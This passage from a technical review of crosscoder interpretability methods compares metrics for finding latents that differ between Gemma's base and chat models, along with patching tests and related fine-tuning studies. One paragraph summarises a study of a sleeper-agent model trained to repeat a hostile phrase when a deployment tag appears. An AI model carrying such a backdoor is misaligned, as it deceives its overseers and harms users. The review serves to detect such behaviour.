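Comparing only the lengths of these latents' vectors can also miss differences in direction. Latent 20384, the one for stereotypes, has a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.918, so its base vector is 16% as long as its chat vector. If the base vector were a weak copy of the chat vector, $\nu^\varepsilon$ would be about 0.16. The published value is −0.10, which by the formula above implies a cosine of about −0.6. The base vector therefore points partly in the opposite direction, and the base model apparently doesn't have a faint version of this concept. The published $\nu^\varepsilon$ is slightly negative for 13 of the 15 latents.

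### Conflicting ranks in the L1 crosscoder

In the L1 crosscoder, the two scores select different latents. Minder and colleagues took the 100 chat-only latents with the lowest $\nu^\varepsilon$ and looked up their ranks by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. They found little relation, and conclude that a stricter cutoff on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would select quite different latents. The five interpretable latents that they describe from this crosscoder are good examples. These are their ranks among the 3,176 chat-only latents:

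| What activates the latent | Rank by $\nu^\varepsilon$ | Rank by $\nu^r$ | Rank by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that need reinterpreting | 54 | 159 | 3,143 | 0.903 |
| Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 36 | 91 | 2,598 | 0.945 |
| Questions about the model itself | 62 | 135 | 2,686 | 0.940 |
| Broad, conceptual questions | 84 | 123 | 2,558 | 0.947 |
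| Complex ethical questions | 404 | 901 | 1,963 | 0.964 |

A $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ cutoff of 0.95 would remove the first four latents, which latent scaling places among the most chat-specific. It would keep the fifth, which has a $\nu^r$ of 0.59 and fails the paper's own test. The ranks show that more than 2,500 latents score above 0.947. A base vector close to zero is therefore normal for a chat-only latent in this crosscoder, and does little to identify which latents are really new.

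In the L1 crosscoder, the latent scaling metrics correlate with how often a latent fires, for reasons that remain unexplained. The rank correlation is 0.83 for $\nu^\varepsilon$ and 0.46 for $\nu^r$. The BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such relation. Ranking an L1 crosscoder's latents by $\nu^\varepsilon$ is therefore close to ranking them by how often they fire. Comparing latents that fire about equally often would show how much of the ranking has to do with the two models.

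### Patching tests on the highest-ranked latents

Correlations between metrics can't show which one picks out the changes that matter for behavior. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching, in four steps:

1. They collected 512 conversations, with user requests from the public dataset UltraChat and answers from Gemma's chat model.
2. For each token, they took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents. Each contribution was the latent's activation multiplied by its chat decoder vector.
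3. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers.
4. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. It is 0 when the two match.

One experiment used the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. It split each group in half, once by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and once by latent scaling, and patched in one half at a time. If a metric identifies important latents, the half it ranks as more chat-specific should move the output further toward the chat model's than the other half does.

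The differences were clearest over the nine tokens after the first token of the answer, where the divergence between the unpatched base activations and the chat model was more than three times as high as over full answers. With BatchTopK, the top half by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling worked, and over these early tokens the top half almost matched the BatchTopK result. Repeating the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat gave similar results.

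This is the best published evidence that either metric tracks behavior, but it covers only the 3,176 latents (4.3% of the dictionary) that rank as highly chat-specific. Neither half contains typical shared latents, so the result doesn't show that a shared latent with a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.58 matters more than one at 0.52, or that one with a cosine of 0.5 matters more than one at 0.9.

The second step also causes a problem for latents that the base model partly has. Only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents are chat-only. Suppose one of the others contributes 1 unit to the base activation and 1.5 to the chat activation. Adding the full chat contribution to the base activation gives 2.5, so a shortfall of 0.5 becomes an excess of 1. If the two decoder vectors are parallel, the patch brings the activation closer to the chat model's only when the chat vector's norm is more than twice the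 base vector's, which is a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ above 0.75. If the experiment added full chat contributions, as the paper describes, counting the base model's share twice could explain some of the bottom half's poor result.

For shared latents, a fairer patch would add only the difference, $f_j(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}})$. The baseline that patches all latents at once in effect does this, and it closed 78% of the early gap, 28 percentage points more than the top half of the BatchTopK group. Shared latents probably account for some of those 28 points, but the effects of different sets don't simply add up, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Patching in the differences for groups of shared latents, sorted by cosine or by norm ratio, would measure it.

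Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested a case where they knew what training had changed. They compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a tag in the prompt indicates deployment. Most of the latents exclusive to one model were interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behavior. This supports using decoder norms to find strong, new behavior. But these latents were again exclusive, and the design set aside about 10,000 other latents, each with a single decoder vector for both models. Any change in the concepts those shared latents represent would have had to appear in other latents or in the error.

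### Changes outside the latents

Over full answers, the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder reconstructs closed 59% of the gap, and the part it fails to reconstruct, its error, closed slightly more. The two figures add up to more than 100%. For small changes, two parts that affected the output independently would close about 100% between them, so the excess suggests that both push the output in similar directions. If so, the error includes more of the same kinds of change that the latents represent. A shared latent with a norm ratio of 1.1 could then belong to a concept that chat-tuning amplified more than that, with the rest of the amplification in the error. The patching test combines all latents, so it can't show whether this happens for any one of them.

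The error version of latent scaling doesn't solve this problem because it fits only one direction, the latent's chat decoder vector, to the remainder. Any part of the change that points in another direction adds nothing to the fit, however strongly it affects the output.

### Naming changes from norms and angles

Sinha and colleagues use norm share and the angle between the decoder vectors to sort shared latents into four kinds: preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so this isn't a base–chat comparison. In all three models, most latents stayed shared under all six tuning methods. They link DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, to rotation. They link ORPO, which combines such pairs with ordinary fine-tuning, to attenuation.

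The constructed changes suggest that the labels for latents should be more cautious. A latent they call attenuated might fire as strongly as before but on fewer prompts, and one they call preserved might have swapped half of its contexts for new ones. Their second piece of evidence for attenuation under ORPO comes from a frozen SAE, in which the original model's most active latent fired less after tuning in two of the three models. But fewer contexts or a rotation would also lower that reading. They also report that the median activation in one model fell by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative, so the size of the effect is unclear.

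Counting shared latents can be misleading even when each latent is classified correctly. KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO kept the most latents shared. A simple classifier on the model's activations became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones after KTO, but worse in two of the three models after ORPO. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability out of 10, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 6.33 to 6.31 after KTO and to 2.12 after ORPO. A model can therefore have a high share of shared latents whether it works as before or has largely broken down. Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the latents, so it remains unknown whether attenuation caused the breakdown.

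### Diverging measures of drift in repeated training

A study of a different kind of training shows a similar disagreement under better controlled conditions. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations on text the models had written themselves. Each generation had a control trained on the same amount of real text. The researchers then compared an SAE from the original model, either frozen or fine-tuned on each generation, across the two lines of models. Differences between the lines come from the self-written text rather than from further training in general, though some could be due to chance because each line used only one random seed.

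By the fifth generation, the models had become clearly worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity on it was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The frozen SAE's reconstructions also worsened, and in Gemma the damage was small at layer 5 but large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the reconstruction damage in both models.

Other measures gave different results. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the SAE's latents to recognize properties such as a text's topic or language. In Pythia, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five latents stayed worse than in the control even after the SAE was fine-tuned. Classifiers that used all latents did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but spread over more latents. In Gemma, the classifiers showed their clearest lasting damage at layer 12, although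 the frozen SAE's reconstructions were worst at layer 19. Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to the classifiers.

Two tests that switch off latents also gave different results. One switches off latents tied to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves. It showed damage in both models, and fine-tuning didn't reliably repair it. The other switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse. It showed no consistent damage.

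Gupte and colleagues explain part of this with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE without thresholds. Suppose it has one latent in a two-dimensional space, where the variance is 10 along the latent's direction and 1 at right angles to it. The frozen autoencoder leaves a variance of 1 unexplained. If the concept doubles in strength, the variance along its direction rises to 40, and the unexplained part is still 1. If the concept rotates to a cosine of 0.6 instead, the unexplained part rises to

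$$1 + (10 - 1)(1 - 0.6^2) = 6.76$$

So the frozen reconstruction error responds to the rotation and misses the doubling, whereas $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ responds to the doubling and misses the rotation.

Good reconstruction also doesn't determine what the individual latents stand for. If $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix of perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 and $\mathbf{Q}$ is any rotation among the latents, the dictionaries $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}$ give the same reconstruction, because

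$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{W}^\top = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top$$

A concept that activated one latent at 1 could activate two latents at about 0.7 each after a 45-degree rotation. A classifier that uses both latents loses nothing, but one that uses a single latent gets a weaker signal mixed with another concept. Sparsity limits such rotations in a real SAE, so this example shows only that latents can lose their separate meanings without any loss in reconstruction.

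A crosscoder trains on both models' activations. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explains 87.6% of the variance across the two models, but each shared latent could still mix several concepts, and the mixture could differ between its base and chat vectors. The latent's norm ratio and cosine would then describe how the mixture changed, and the concept named in its explanation may have changed by a different amount or not at all.
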